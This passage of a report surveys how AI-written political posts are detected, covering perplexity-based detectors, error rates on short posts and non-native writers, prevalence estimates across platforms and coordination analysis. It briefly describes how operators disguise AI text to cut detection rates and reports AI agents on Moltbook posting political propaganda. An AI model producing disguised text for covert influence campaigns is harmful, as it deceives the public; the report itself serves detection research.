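Perplexity = exp(−(1/n) × [log P(w₁) + log P(w₂ | w₁) + … + log P(wₙ | w₁, …, wₙ₋₁)])

If a model gives the four tokens in a text probabilities of 0.5, 0.25, 0.5 and 0.25, the text's perplexity is 2.8. On average, each token was about as hard to predict as one drawn from 2.8 equally likely tokens. LLMs favor probable tokens, so their text tends to have lower perplexity than human writing, and the detector flags texts whose perplexity falls below a threshold.

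Perplexity also depends on the subject. *Spotting LLMs With Binoculars* (Hans, Schwarzschild and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a chatbot asked to write about a capybara who is an astrophysicist. The answer is predictable given the request, but a detector has access only to the answer. The unusual combination of words gives the text high perplexity, so the detector wrongly classifies it as human-written.

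**DetectGPT** compares a text with altered versions of itself. Mitchell, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *DetectGPT*, describe three steps:

1. A second language model replaces about 15 percent of the words, and repeats this to make up to 100 slightly different versions.
2. The LLM under suspicion computes the probability of the original and of each version.
3. The detector subtracts the average for the versions from the figure for the original:

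d = log P(original) − average of log P(altered version)

Text written by an LLM tends to be near a local peak in the model's probabilities, so almost any change makes it less probable and d is large. Human text is seldom near such a peak, so changes make it more probable about as often as less probable, and d is close to zero. *Fast-DetectGPT* (2023) saves computing time by examining the probabilities of individual tokens instead of scoring many rewritten texts.

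**Binoculars**, the method that Hans and colleagues propose, corrects perplexity for the subject by using two similar language models, A and B. It divides the surprise of the actual words by the surprise that a machine's choices would have caused in the same places:

Score = log perplexity of the text to B ÷ log cross-perplexity of A and B

Log cross-perplexity = −(1/n) × Σᵢ Σᵥ P_A(v | earlier tokens) × log P_B(v | earlier tokens)

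The inner sum covers every token v that could come next at position i. An odd subject raises both parts of the ratio, so the ratio stays fairly stable. The capybara text scored 0.73, well below the threshold of 0.901, so Binoculars correctly flagged it as AI-written. On news, stories and student essays, Binoculars caught over 90 percent of ChatGPT's texts with a false positive rate of 0.01 percent.

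**RAIDAR**, the method that Icard and colleagues used on CopyCop's French articles, has an LLM rewrite a text and takes small changes as a sign of AI. A common way to measure the change is:

Similarity = 1 − (characters inserted, deleted or replaced ÷ length of the longer text)

RAIDAR works with any chatbot because it does not require access to a model's probabilities, but its results depend on how the user words the rewriting request.

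### Why short posts are hard

These methods get a little evidence from each word, so a short post provides little in total. In the four-token example, swapping one token with a probability of 0.25 for one with a probability of 0.01 raises the perplexity from 2.8 to 6.3. The same swap in a 200-token text with the same starting perplexity raises it only from 2.83 to 2.87. A single odd word can therefore decide the result for a short reply. RAIDAR has the same problem, since changing one six-letter word in a 40-character reply lowers its similarity by as much as 0.15.

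Janga and Zhan (2026), in *How Short Is Too Short?*, measured the effect of length on detection using passages from Wikipedia, news articles and Amazon reviews, along with AI versions generated by two open-weight models. They set a separate threshold for each length so that about 5 percent of human passages were flagged as AI-written. The last column shows how many human passages were flagged when they used the 200-token threshold for every length.

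| Length in tokens | AI text caught by perplexity alone | AI text caught by Binoculars | Human text flagged by Binoculars with the 200-token threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3.7% | 10.5% | 29.4% |
| 20 | 5.1% | 13.0% | 24.0% |
| 50 | 9.7% | 21.6% | 16.7% |
| 100 | 20.8% | 29.3% | 19.1% |
| 200 | 36.3% | 59.1% | 6.8% |

A post of 280 characters has roughly 60 tokens. At 10 tokens, perplexity alone did no better than flagging passages at random.

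The last column rises for short passages because their scores scatter more widely, which pushes more human writers past a fixed threshold. If the average human score stays the same at every length, theory predicts:

False positive rate at length n = 1 − Φ(z × √(n/n₀))

Here n₀ is the length used to set the threshold, z is the distance from the average human score to the threshold in standard deviations, and Φ(x) is the share of a bell curve below x. For a false positive rate of 1 percent, z is 2.33. At a quarter of n₀, the square root is one half, so the distance falls to 1.16 standard deviations and the false positive rate rises to 12.2 percent.

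Perplexity alone showed the opposite pattern. Short human passages were harder for the model to predict, so the 200-token threshold flagged only 1 percent of them at 10 tokens, but it caught even less AI text.

Janga and Zhan also derived how long a text must be to reach a given detection rate. The required length grows with the inverse square of the gap between the average scores of human and AI texts, so if a new model halves the gap, the detector needs four times as many words. They estimate that a detector using perplexity alone would need about 1,100 tokens to catch 80 percent of AI texts at a 5 percent false positive rate.

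Setting a classifier's threshold by text length helps protect human writers from false flags. *Unchecked or Falsely Accused?* (2026) tested classifiers on Kazakh and found that one flagged 26.9 percent of 50-word human texts at a threshold of 0.5. A threshold chosen for that length cut this to 1.5 percent, and the classifier still caught 79.4 percent of AI excerpts. It did worse on text from two Kazakh models whose answers are naturally short. Another option, which Janga and Zhan recommend, is to return no verdict when a text is too short.

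Political posts are also hard to classify because they are full of slogans, hashtags and talking points. After "Make America Great", the next word is almost certain whoever is typing, so a sincere supporter who repeats the slogan produces text with low perplexity. A post may also quote an AI-written article, or a person may write it in Spanish and have a chatbot translate it. The labels "human" and "AI" fit such posts poorly, because the right label depends on whether the person checking cares about the opinion, the original draft or the final wording.

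### Tests on social media posts

An early benchmark, *TweepFake* (Fagni, Falchi and colleagues, 2021), contained 25,572 tweets, half of them from bots that imitated particular accounts. The best detector was right about 90 percent of the time. Many of the bots used methods much cruder than an LLM, and the most advanced used GPT-2, so the figure is now of historical interest.

Later tests show that detection depends heavily on whether the detector's developers had examples from the model that wrote the text. Dawkins and colleagues also ran detectors on their political tweets, half of which were written by humans.

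| Detector | Accuracy on standard GPT-4o | Accuracy on GPT-4o with extra training on tweets |
|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa classifier trained on tweets from the same model | 99.9% | 71.6% |
| GPTZero, a commercial detector | 94.5% | 49.4% |
| Binoculars with its standard threshold | 56.9% | 49.9% |

The first row is an ideal case, because an operator would not hand over a private model. When the researchers instead trained the classifier on tweets from standard GPT-4o, a closely related model, its accuracy on tweets from the specially trained version fell to about 50 percent.

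A classifier can also fail on human writing that differs from its training data. Da Silva Gameiro, Kucharavy and Dolamic (2024), in *LLM Detectors Still Fall Short of Real World*, tested detectors on news-like posts of 500 characters, with thresholds set for a 5 percent false positive rate. Their best classifier caught 95 percent of posts by Zephyr, an open-weight chatbot, compared with 88 percent for GPTZero and 86 percent for Fast-DetectGPT. But its human-written training examples came from CNN, and it wrongly flagged 40 percent of human-written BBC articles. Fast-DetectGPT, which needs no such training, stayed at 5 percent. A classifier trained on news could do even worse on angry replies, which resemble CNN articles less than BBC articles do.

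Trokhymovych, Baeza-Yates and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Creation and Detection of AI-Generated Social Bot Content*, built more realistic training data by having two open-weight models imitate real Reddit and Telegram users in real discussions, in 17 languages. They report results as AUC, the probability that a random AI post scores higher than a random human post, where 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. Their best classifier reached 0.97, compared with 0.67 for Binoculars. On posts under 50 characters, the classifier scored 0.92 and Binoculars 0.62; on posts over 150, they scored 0.99 and 0.78.

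However, the same classifier had an AUC of only 0.71 on real posts from a 2023 collection that includes the fox8 botnet. Today's bots may be even harder to detect, since those bots had revealed themselves and used older models. AUC can also make a detector look better than it is, because it covers all thresholds, including ones that would flag far too many people. Hans and colleagues found that AUC is often a poor guide to detection rates when the false positive rate must stay below 1 percent.

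Trokhymovych and colleagues got much better results by averaging the scores of all of an account's posts. One of their classifiers went from 0.72 to 0.99 on the 2023 collection, and 20 posts per account were enough for about 0.97. Averaging works when errors are random, because they cancel out, but it does not help a person whose normal style resembles an LLM's. Each additional post repeats the error and makes the wrong verdict look more certain.

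Commercial detectors have done better in some tests. Jabarian and Imas's *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection* (2025) tested detectors on human passages and versions of them by four LLMs, with separate results for passages of under 50 words. Pangram wrongly flagged at most 2.5 percent of the short human passages in any genre, and GPTZero at most 3.3 percent. Among short reviews and blog posts, Pangram missed at most 6.7 percent of any model's texts, and GPTZero at most 20 percent. Both missed a larger share of short news passages, but the percentages imply that there were only nine of these per model.

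The passages Jabarian and Imas tested were not social media posts, and the human-written ones dated from before 2020. Another reason for caution is that the best detection threshold varied with the type of text. In their main comparison, Pangram's best threshold was 0.002 for restaurant reviews and 1 for novels. They could work out these thresholds because they knew who had written each passage, which a platform would not know.

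Many posts are also too short for Pangram, which requires at least 70 tokens and works best on complete sentences totaling more than 100 words, according to Gueorguieva, Tran and Weber (2026) in *Measuring Generative AI Content in Political Campaigns*. They dropped shorter samples and treated their results for X with caution. The 70-token minimum would exclude practically every comment from the covert Philippine campaign "High Five", which mostly asked ChatGPT for ten words or fewer.

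### Imitation and deliberate disguise

Detectors miss more AI-written text when the model imitates a specific author. In June 2026, Epoch AI tested Pangram, GPTZero and Originality.ai on passages of about 500 words. The human passages came from 99 bloggers, fiction writers and scientists, and Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote the AI passages on matching topics. When the models were given a basic request, the detectors missed at most 1 percent of the AI passages. When the models imitated a specific author, Pangram missed 10 percent, GPTZero 11 percent and Originality.ai 18 percent.

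Miss rates were highest for scientific writing, at 24 to 29 percent. For blog posts, the genre closest to political posts, they were 4, 6 and 19 percent. Pangram and GPTZero sometimes labeled a passage "Mixed", which Epoch AI counted as a miss. Counting that label as a success would lower their overall miss rates to 6 and 9 percent.

The test suggests that current detectors handle imitation fairly well in long texts. It does not show how well they would work on a 40-word reply, which has fewer places for the imitation to fail and gives the detector less text to measure. Influence operations also usually base their personas on types, such as a veteran or a mother, so an operator may not need to match any real person's style.

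Some operators may disguise AI text. Da Silva Gameiro and colleagues found that simple changes to how a model generated its posts could cut Fast-DetectGPT's detection rate from 86 to 24 percent, although their own classifier was much less affected. Jabarian and Imas ran AI passages through a commercial rewriting service. One detector then missed about half or more of the passages in most genres, while another still caught nearly all the longer ones. A detector's performance on ordinary chatbot text is therefore a poor guide to its performance on disguised text, and results for one kind of disguise do not carry over to others.

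### Why most flags can be wrong

Detectors have the same problem as readers who try to spot AI posts themselves: when few posts are AI-written, most flags can be wrong. The share of flags that are correct is:

Correct flags = (s × D) ÷ (s × D + (1 − s) × F)

where s is the share of posts that are AI-written, D the detection rate and F the false positive rate. The table applies this to 1 million posts. The first detector is an invented, rather good one with a detection rate of 95 percent and a false positive rate of 1 percent. The second has roughly the rates that Janga and Zhan measured for Binoculars at 50 tokens, 21.6 and 5 percent.

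| Detector | AI-written posts | AI posts flagged | Human posts flagged | Correct flags |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good detector | 20,000 (2%) | 19,000 | 9,800 | 66% |
| Good detector | 1,000 (0.1%) | 950 | 9,990 | 8.7% |
| Binoculars at 50 tokens | 20,000 (2%) | 4,320 | 49,000 | 8.1% |
| Binoculars at 50 tokens | 1,000 (0.1%) | 216 | 49,950 | 0.4% |

The good detector performs equally well in both of its rows. Its flags become less reliable only because there are fewer AI posts to find, while the number of people it wrongly flags hardly changes.

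For 90 percent of its flags to be correct when 0.1 percent of posts are AI-written, the good detector would need a false positive rate of about 0.01 percent, or one human post in 10,000. Such a low rate is hard to confirm. Pangram and GPTZero flagged none of Epoch AI's 495 human passages, but a detector that wrongly flags 0.6 percent of human text would still have about a 5 percent chance of the same result. At that rate, only about one flag in seven would be correct if 0.1 percent of posts were AI-written. Confirming a rate of 0.01 percent takes tens of thousands of human posts, ideally from the same platform and on the same subjects as the posts being checked.

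A detector's flag is more useful when there is already reason for suspicion. If an investigator has found 400 accounts that were opened on the same days and praise the same official, AI text may be common among them, and a much larger share of the detector's flags will then be correct. Trokhymovych and colleagues advise against automatic bans based on their classifiers and want a person to review any penalty.

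### Errors against non-native writers

False positives affect some groups of writers more than others. The best-known evidence comes from *GPT detectors are biased against non-native English writers* (Liang, Yuksekgonul and colleagues, 2023), which tested detectors on essays that people had written for TOEFL, a test of English as a foreign language. According to a summary by Hans and colleagues, commercial detectors wrongly marked between 48 and 76 percent of the essays as AI-written. A likely reason is that learners rely on common words and simple constructions, which are easy for a language model to predict. A detector that treats predictable wording as a sign of AI will therefore tend to flag their writing.

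Developers replied that only particular detectors had the problem. Mitchell and colleagues argued that it showed the advantage of methods like DetectGPT, which do not learn from a fixed set of human examples. Hans and colleagues tested Binoculars on essays by English learners and found it equally accurate on the originals and on versions with corrected grammar. Detectors have changed greatly since 2023, so the old percentages are not a reliable guide to current products.

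The newer evidence does not settle the matter, though. Janga and Zhan cite a 2026 study of 13 detectors in which false positive rates ranged from 0 to 100 percent, and which found that editing style could distort such comparisons. Their own results show that the false positive rate can be low on average but high for one group. At 50 tokens, a perplexity threshold that flagged about 5 percent of human passages overall flagged 13.2 percent of those from Wikipedia and 0.8 percent of those from news. Non-native writers could likewise be flagged more often than the average suggests on a platform where most people are native speakers. Janga and Zhan did not test non-native writing separately. Nor did Jabarian and Imas, or Epoch AI, whose human authors were well-known writers.

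Performance also varies between languages. The best classifier from Trokhymovych and colleagues had an AUC of at least 0.93 in 16 languages but only 0.73 in Chinese, an important language for research on influence operations.

An immigrant who complains about a visa rule in careful, plain English may be more likely to have the post wrongly labeled as AI-written, and then removed or dismissed by other people as a bot's. Immigrants may also have more reason to use a chatbot for help with English. A detector would then label the wording correctly, but a moderator who removes the post would still silence a real person.

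### What a positive result proves

A correct flag shows that an LLM produced much of the wording, not that the account is deceptive or part of a coordinated campaign. A nurse who uses ChatGPT to tidy a complaint and an influence operator posing as a nurse can publish nearly identical posts, so investigators need evidence about the account to tell them apart.

Dawkins and colleagues also describe AI detection as usually one piece of evidence in a broader assessment. It can be valuable evidence. If an account claims that a grieving father wrote every word himself, a reliable finding of AI text contradicts the claim. If dozens of supposedly unconnected accounts all switch to AI text in the same week, the timing suggests a common operator, even though no single post would.

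A negative result is even weaker evidence about whether a post is honest. The Internet Research Agency's employees wrote their own posts, so a detector should have classified those posts as human-written. It should also give that result for most of the copied articles on the International Burke Institute's website.

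## How much political posting is written with AI

The AI-written share of all posts may differ from the share of political posts, of the posts people view, or of the posts that covert campaigns publish. Researchers have estimated the share of all posts on several platforms, mostly for longer posts. For political posts, they have estimated it for American candidates and, more roughly, for a large Reddit forum. Nobody seems to have measured the share of views or of covert campaigns' posts.

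### Estimating a total with an imperfect detector

A detector that is often wrong about single posts can still give a good estimate of the total, as long as we know how often it errs. If s is the true AI-written share, D the detection rate and F the false positive rate, then:

Flagged share = s × D + (1 − s) × F

Solving for s gives:

Corrected share = (flagged share − F) ÷ (D − F)

If a detector flags 12 percent of posts, catches 85 percent of AI-written ones and wrongly flags 1 percent of human-written ones, the corrected share of AI-written posts is (0.12 − 0.01) ÷ (0.85 − 0.01), or about 13 percent. This calculation doesn't require knowing which posts were wrongly flagged. Out of 1,000 posts, about 131 would be AI-written. The detector would catch about 111 of those and wrongly flag about 9 of the other 869, for a total of 120 flags, or 12 percent.

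The correction fails if the error rates were measured on a different kind of post. Suppose a second platform also has 13 percent AI-written posts, but they are shorter and the detector catches only 40 percent of them. It then flags about 6 percent of all posts. A researcher who assumes a detection rate of 85 percent gets a corrected share of about 6 percent, and wrongly concludes that the second platform has less than half as much AI writing as the first. The same mistake can hide a rise in AI writing over time if text from newer models is harder to detect.

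The false positive rate is easier to measure than the detection rate, because researchers can run the detector on text from before ChatGPT. Pew Research Center's *How much of the internet is written with AI* (2026) ran Open Pangram, a detector from the company Pangram, on almost half a million English-language web pages. It flagged about 1 percent of .com pages from 2021, when hardly anyone was publishing LLM text, so nearly all of those flags were probably mistakes. By early 2026, it flagged 9.35 percent. To measure the detection rate, researchers have to generate their own examples and hope that real ones are similar, because nobody knows which recent posts are AI-written.

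### The share of all posts

Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2024) provide an early baseline in *Are We in the AI-Generated Text World Already?*, using about 2.4 million articles, answers and comments. They trained a detector, OSM-Det, on text from 12 LLMs and measured its false positive rate on each platform. On Medium, a site for long articles, the share flagged as AI-written rose from 1.8 percent in January 2022 to 37 percent in October 2024. On Reddit it rose only from 1.3 to 2.5 percent by July 2024.

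Assuming OSM-Det catches 98 percent of AI text, roughly its accuracy in tests, the correction barely changes the Medium figure, which becomes 36.6 percent. The Reddit figure falls much more, to 0.8 percent, using the measured false positive rate of 1.7 percent. That rate may be too high, because OSM-Det flagged only 1.3 percent of Reddit comments posted before ChatGPT. Using 1.3 percent raises the Reddit estimate by half, to 1.2 percent, because a small error in the false positive rate can change the result a lot when AI text is rare.

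The newest figures come from two companies that sell detectors and offer browser extensions that scan posts as people scroll. *AI Content Is Everywhere on Social Media, Especially LinkedIn* (Spero, 2026) reports that Pangram flagged 13.8 percent of 1,002,627 posts from users who agreed to share their data as fully AI-generated. *Scrolling through ghosts* (Cui, 2026) reports that GPTZero flagged 18 percent of the posts it scanned on five platforms between July and October.

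| Source | Platform and period | Sample | Detector | Flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sun and colleagues | Medium, October 2024 | Articles | OSM-Det | 37% |
| Sun and colleagues | Reddit, July 2024 | Comments | OSM-Det | 2.5% |
| Spero | X, April to June 2026 | Posts over 50 words on users' screens | Pangram 3.3 | 10% |
| Spero | Reddit, April to June 2026 | Posts and replies over 50 words on users' screens | Pangram 3.3 | 4.4% |
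| Cui | LinkedIn, July to October 2026 | Posts on users' screens | GPTZero | 42% |
| Cui | Facebook, July to October 2026 | Posts on users' screens | GPTZero | 25% |
| Cui | X, July to October 2026 | Posts on users' screens | GPTZero | 13% |
| Cui | Reddit, July to October 2026 | Posts on users' screens | GPTZero | About 5% |

The two companies' figures for X and Reddit are close, which gives them some support. But both companies benefit from high numbers, and both rely on data from people who chose to install a detector. Spero told 404 Media (*LinkedIn and X Are Flooded With AI Spam, Browsing Data Suggests*) that Pangram's figure is probably a lower bound, because these people tend to block or mute accounts that post AI text. That is plausible, but people may also install a detector because they see an unusual amount of AI text in their feeds, which would raise the figure.

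The overall averages of 13.8 and 18 percent are less useful than the figures for each platform, because the averages depend on where the users spend their time. At GPTZero's rates, a sample split evenly between LinkedIn and Reddit would average about 24 percent, while one that was a tenth LinkedIn and the rest Reddit would average about 9 percent.

Longer posts are also flagged as AI-written more often. The Decoder's *LinkedIn is the undisputed king of long-form AI slop* reports that Pangram flagged 9 percent of X posts of 50 to 250 words and 29 percent of longer ones. On Reddit it flagged 3 and 13 percent. Detectors catch more of the AI text in long posts, which could produce such a gap even if people used AI equally often for both lengths. However, Jabarian and Imas found that Pangram missed few AI-written reviews and blog posts even under 50 words, so people probably do use AI more for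 long posts.

Pangram left out posts under 50 words, which excluded the short comments that many exposed campaigns relied on. On Reddit, it classified 98.1 percent of the replies it scanned as human-written, while it classified 11.6 percent of the posts that started a thread as AI-written.

Estimates also depend on what counts as AI-written. Pangram classified 23.9 percent of articles on X, a longer format than ordinary posts, as fully AI-generated and another 22.9 percent as a mixture of human and AI writing. Including the mixed articles therefore raises the share from about a quarter to nearly half.

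### Candidates' posts

None of those figures is specific to politics. The largest study of declared political campaigns, by Gueorguieva and colleagues, covered 12,977 candidates in American federal, state and mayoral races from 2023 to 2025. They ran Pangram on text from the candidates' websites, emails and X accounts, and counted both "AI" and "Mixed" results as AI use.

| Material | Text samples | Flagged |
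|---|---|---|
| Campaign websites | 12,206 | 7.5% |
| X posts | 15,714 | 8.2% |
| Emails | 2,076 | 3.7% |
| All text | 29,996 | 7.6% |

The 8.2 percent figure for X covers only posts of at least 70 tokens. If candidates, like other users, use AI more for long posts, the share of all their X posts written with AI is lower.

Gueorguieva and colleagues did not correct the flagged shares for detector errors. Pangram claims a false positive rate of 0.01 percent for its current model. If that rate held for campaign posts, the corrected share for X would be 9.1 percent if the detector caught 90 percent of AI text, and 13.7 percent if it caught only 60 percent. But campaign posts are full of stock phrases, so false positives may be more common than Pangram claims. With a false positive rate of 2 percent and a detection rate of 90 percent, the corrected share would be 7 percent. A range of about 7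 to 14 percent is therefore reasonable for these longer posts.

Gueorguieva and colleagues scored each campaign from 0 to 1 on how much of its text and images appeared to come from AI. The average score rose significantly from 2024 to 2025 in races for the US House and both chambers of state legislatures, and from 2023 to 2024 in mayoral races.

Incumbents scored about 20 percent lower than challengers. Political Wire's *Candidate Websites Are Filled with AI-Written Text* (2026) quotes a New York Times report that campaigns short of money had rapidly adopted AI tools. The earlier data give little support for lack of money as the explanation, since campaigns with about $238,000 scored nearly 4 percent higher than those with about $20,000 after Gueorguieva and colleagues accounted for incumbency, party and type of race. Both differences are small in absolute terms because most campaigns scored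 close to zero.

Candidates rarely told voters about their AI use. The researchers searched the website text for disclosures and found only one, a sentence saying the site contained AI-created content. They also checked 505 X posts with images that appeared to be AI-generated and found no label from the candidate or X. They did not report a similar check of text posts on X, so the evidence of non-disclosure is strongest for websites and images. Most of this non-disclosure was probably legal, since state laws mainly cover deceptive content.

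Spending records are not a reliable measure of how much political posting is written with AI. Researchers matched 129 candidates to reports of spending on AI tools, and detectors found no AI content from about half of them. Many of the tools were for calling or texting voters, and a candidate who uses a free chatbot has no spending to report.

Politicians in other countries also seldom disclose AI use. *Detecting undisclosed LLM-generated content in parliamentary texts* (2026), a study of statements in the British and Swedish parliaments, notes that official publications largely lack such disclosures. These statements are formal and aides often help write them, so they are weak evidence about politicians' posts.

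### Political discussion among ordinary users

La Cava, Aiello and Tagarelli (2025), in *Machines in the Crowd?*, come closest to measuring AI writing in ordinary political discussion. They ran the detector Fast-DetectGPT on comments in 51 Reddit communities from 2022 to 2024. In r/politics, the share of comments flagged as AI-written peaked at 1.28 percent in September 2023. Discussion communities had the lowest rates of the five types of community, perhaps because people go there to express their own views.

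The researchers set a very strict threshold of 0.99 to avoid false positives. Lowering it to 0.95 doubled the estimate for Reddit as a whole. They also excluded comments under 250 tokens, which removed about three-quarters of their data. The 1.28 percent is therefore the share of long comments that the detector was very confident were AI-written, and the true share may have been several times higher.

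The detector probably still flagged some human-written comments as AI. In r/teenagers, it flagged comments even before ChatGPT came out. La Cava and colleagues suggest that users there had early text generators, but also describe the comments as repetitive, with little punctuation. Teenagers can write like that without help, and repetitive text is easy for a language model to predict. In most other communities, the flagged share began to rise only when ChatGPT arrived, which suggests that false positives were less of a problem there.

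Wang, Anbudurai and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Polarize Ideologically but Moderate Affectively in Online Political Discourse*, looked for indirect signs of AI help in Reddit's largest political forum, such as longer comments and lower perplexity. After ChatGPT's release, these signs grew strongest among people who commented less often. Comments that seemed AI-assisted were also more likely to echo the post they answered. The researchers acknowledge that they cannot identify individual AI-assisted comments with certainty. Their method also does not show what share of comments were written with AI, because a few fully AI-written comments could change the averages as much as many lightly edited ones.

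*Tracing artificial campaigns in social media streams* (Grimme, 2026) reports increasing amounts of AI-generated content and coordinated activity in social media data for the 2024 US presidential election. The method combines a detector's results for single messages across users, topics and time, so it is better suited to finding campaigns than to estimating how much of the conversation AI wrote.

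Gueorguieva and colleagues compare their results with an estimate that 12 percent of the images users posted on X about that election were AI-generated. This figure is easy to mistake for a share of all posts. None of these studies covers Bluesky, and La Cava and colleagues think both Bluesky and X would need detectors designed for short posts.

### Moltbook, a platform for AI agents

Moltbook is a site like Reddit whose members are AI agents. People register the agents and give them instructions, and the agents then post and comment on their own. *Large-Scale Analysis of Persuasive Content on Moltbook* (Jose, Nair and Greenstadt, 2026) examined 673,127 posts from the site. An LLM labeled 1 percent of them as political propaganda, meaning political posts that used persuasive techniques to push an agenda. These made up 42 percent of all political posts in the sample.

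According to the paper's summary, 4 percent of agents produced 51 percent of the propaganda. From the detailed figures, this appears to mean 4 percent of the 1,402 agents that posted any propaganda, or roughly 56 of the 93,714 agents on the site (about 0.06 percent). Other agents mostly did not join in, and 69 percent of the comments under propaganda posts were neither political nor propaganda.

These numbers come from a site meant to contain only AI text, so they do not measure how common AI writing is on human platforms. The 1 percent is the share of AI posts on Moltbook that are political propaganda, while the other studies estimate the share of posts that are AI-written. The agents have no human public to win over on the site, and their owners may have registered them out of curiosity. Jose and colleagues add that one person may control several agents and that some agents may be people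 posing as AI. The study is better evidence that a few accounts can produce most of the propaganda, which also happens on human platforms.

### Views and covert campaigns

The share of views can differ greatly from the share of posts. Suppose 10 of 100 posts are AI-written and get 50 views each, while the human-written posts get 200 each. AI then accounts for 10 percent of posts but only 2.7 percent of views. If one of the AI posts gets 20,000 views, the AI share of views rises to 53 percent. Views of the AI-written "Fish Food" tweets varied even more than in this example.

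404 Media presents the Pangram data as a measure of the AI content that people see, which is only partly right. The extension scans only posts that appear on a user's screen, but Pangram counts each post once, however many of its users saw it. A viral post therefore has the same weight as one that a single user saw.

Evidence from likes and votes is mixed on whether AI posts get more or less attention. Sun and colleagues found that Medium articles flagged by their detector averaged 69 likes, compared with 128 for the rest. La Cava and colleagues found that flagged comments in r/politics scored higher than human ones in August and October 2024, but they did not account for the topic or the author's popularity. Platforms have the view counts needed to answer the question.

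The share that comes from covert campaigns is even harder to estimate, because a detector cannot distinguish a hidden operator's posts from those of a sincere person who used a chatbot. AI might write 10 percent of the political posts on a platform without any covert campaign, or only 0.1 percent, all for one hidden network.

We also can't work out from the exposed campaigns how many covert posts are AI-written, because investigators are probably more likely to find campaigns that use AI. A platform could get a better estimate by randomly sampling the networks it removes for coordinated behavior and checking how much of their text is AI-written, though this would still miss the networks it hadn't found.

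## Detecting fake accounts and coordination

Text detectors examine wording, not who is behind an account, so investigators also compare accounts with each other. An operator who runs 50 accounts often leaves similarities among them that no single post reveals.

Pacheco, Hui and colleagues (2020), in *Uncovering Coordinated Networks on Social Media*, give shared usernames as an example of coordination. It is normal for one account to change its name, but they found 23 accounts that took the same name within five days in March 2017. Another six accounts passed seven names among themselves, including @ProTrumpMvmt and @AntiTrumpMvmt, and seemed to be seeking donations from both Trump's supporters and his opponents.

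This approach works whether people or software write the posts. Schoch and colleagues used a version of it to catch the Internet Research Agency's human-run accounts.

### From accounts to clusters

The method assumes that people who act independently will differ from each other in what they post and when. Pacheco and colleagues describe a general procedure:

1. Choose the traces to compare, such as links, hashtags, images, posting times or profile details. Leave out accounts with too little activity to judge.
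2. List each account's traces, and give less weight to common ones. Many unrelated people mention the same celebrity.
3. Measure how similar each pair of accounts is.
4. Connect the pairs whose similarity is suspiciously high. Accounts joined by these connections form a cluster.
5. Read the posts and profiles in each cluster by hand.

A simple measure for the third step is the Jaccard coefficient:

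Similarity = traces that both accounts have ÷ traces that at least one of them has

If one account links to ten websites, another links to eight, and six are the same, the similarity is 6 ÷ 12, or 0.5.

The resulting network can connect accounts that never follow or reply to each other, as *Detection and Characterization of Coordinated Online Behavior* (2024) points out. Investigators usually keep only the strongest connections. *Israel-Hamas War on X* (2026) compared accounts by their reposts, hashtags, links, vocabulary and images, and kept the strongest 1 in 100,000 connections. This left 542 accounts in 11 clusters, or 1.1 percent of the 49,333 accounts that had any similarity to another account. This strict cutoff reduces false alarms but misses accounts that coordinate more loosely.

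### Three accounts that never share a sentence

Suppose three accounts post these invented messages one morning:

| Account | Time | Post |
|---|---|---|
| A | 8:02 | So the mayor raises bus fares and scraps the night routes. Brilliant. |
| B | 8:04 | My shift ends at 1 a.m. How do I get home when the late buses are gone? |
| C | 8:05 | Paying more for fewer buses after midnight. Who voted for this? |

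Software that looks for copied sentences finds nothing here. Software that compares meaning may still match the posts. It turns each one into a list of numbers, called an embedding, so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. It then compares two lists, a and b, by their cosine similarity:

Similarity = (a · b) ÷ (|a| × |b|)

A score of 1 means that the lists point in the same direction, and unrelated posts score close to 0.

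One match proves little, so suppose the three accounts do this four days in a row, each day with a new claim about the buses and all within five minutes. If each account posted at a random moment in some period, and r is five minutes divided by the length of that period, the chance of all three landing within five minutes of each other is:

Chance = 3r² − 2r³

In a 16-hour day, the chance of that happening is about 1 in 12,000. The chance of it happening four days in a row is about 1 in 23 quadrillion.

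But people do not post at random times. Suppose a newspaper publishes a bus story at 8:00 every morning and the same 1,000 readers comment on it within the hour. The chance that a given three of them all post within five minutes of each other is about 1 in 51 on any one day. The chance that they do so four days in a row is about 1 in 6.7 million. But 1,000 readers form 166 million possible groups of three, so about 25 groups would post within five minutes of each other on all four days by chance.

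An investigator who found A, B and C in that crowd would need other evidence, such as a shared creation date, links to websites on one server or constant replies to the same few politicians.

### What counts as chance

Iannucci, Matakos and Kivelä (2026), in *Statistical Detectability of Coordination*, looked for coordination in data on 26 known influence operations. They built a separate network for each type of action, such as reposting or using a hashtag, and tested whether pairs of accounts acted closer together in time than chance would explain. They defined chance in four ways. In the loosest definition, they spread actions evenly over the whole period. In the strictest, they kept the times when people in general had reacted to each item, so two accounts sharing a viral post in the same hour did not look suspicious.

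The theory predicted that a fast search could detect the operation in 84 percent of the networks under the loosest definition, compared with 36 percent under the strictest. Part of this gap arose because the data included only a sample of ordinary users, so many items had too few reactions for the strictest definition to work.

The size of the group matters too. Iannucci and colleagues gave each pair of accounts a score based on its p-value, the probability that chance alone would produce timing at least that close:

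Score = −log p − 1

Independent pairs average zero. According to the theory, a fast search can detect a group of k accounts among n if the average score inside the group exceeds the smaller of these two numbers:

√n ÷ (k − 1)  and  √(2n(n − 1)) ÷ (k(k − 1))

Among 10,000 accounts, a group of 50 needs an average score of about 2.04 to be detectable, or a typical p-value of 0.05. A group of 200 needs only 0.36, or a typical p-value of 0.26, compared with 0.37 by chance alone. Large campaigns can therefore be detected from much fainter similarities between accounts than small ones can.

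In theory, combining seven equally strong and independent kinds of evidence would lower the required score by a factor of √7, or about 2.6. The actual gain was smaller because most pairs of accounts shared only one or two kinds of action.

Iannucci and colleagues also found that their search methods returned an unusually dense cluster in nearly every network, even when that cluster was not the operation. A dense cluster gives investigators a place to start reading but is not by itself evidence of coordination. The loose definitions of chance recovered the known operations best, perhaps because platforms had mostly caught accounts whose timing differed from that of ordinary users. If so, the method may do worse on operations that nobody has found yet.

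### What paraphrasing hides

Researchers seldom know for certain which real accounts belong to a campaign. *TeleTwin* (Antonakaki and Ioannidis, 2026) avoids this problem by adding invented campaigns to real data from 195 public Telegram channels that covered the wars in Gaza and Iran in 2025. An open-weight model wrote the posts for 5 to 20 fake channels per campaign, and none of these posts were put on Telegram. Each fake channel had ten ordinary posts a day as cover and usually four that pushed a fictional claim.

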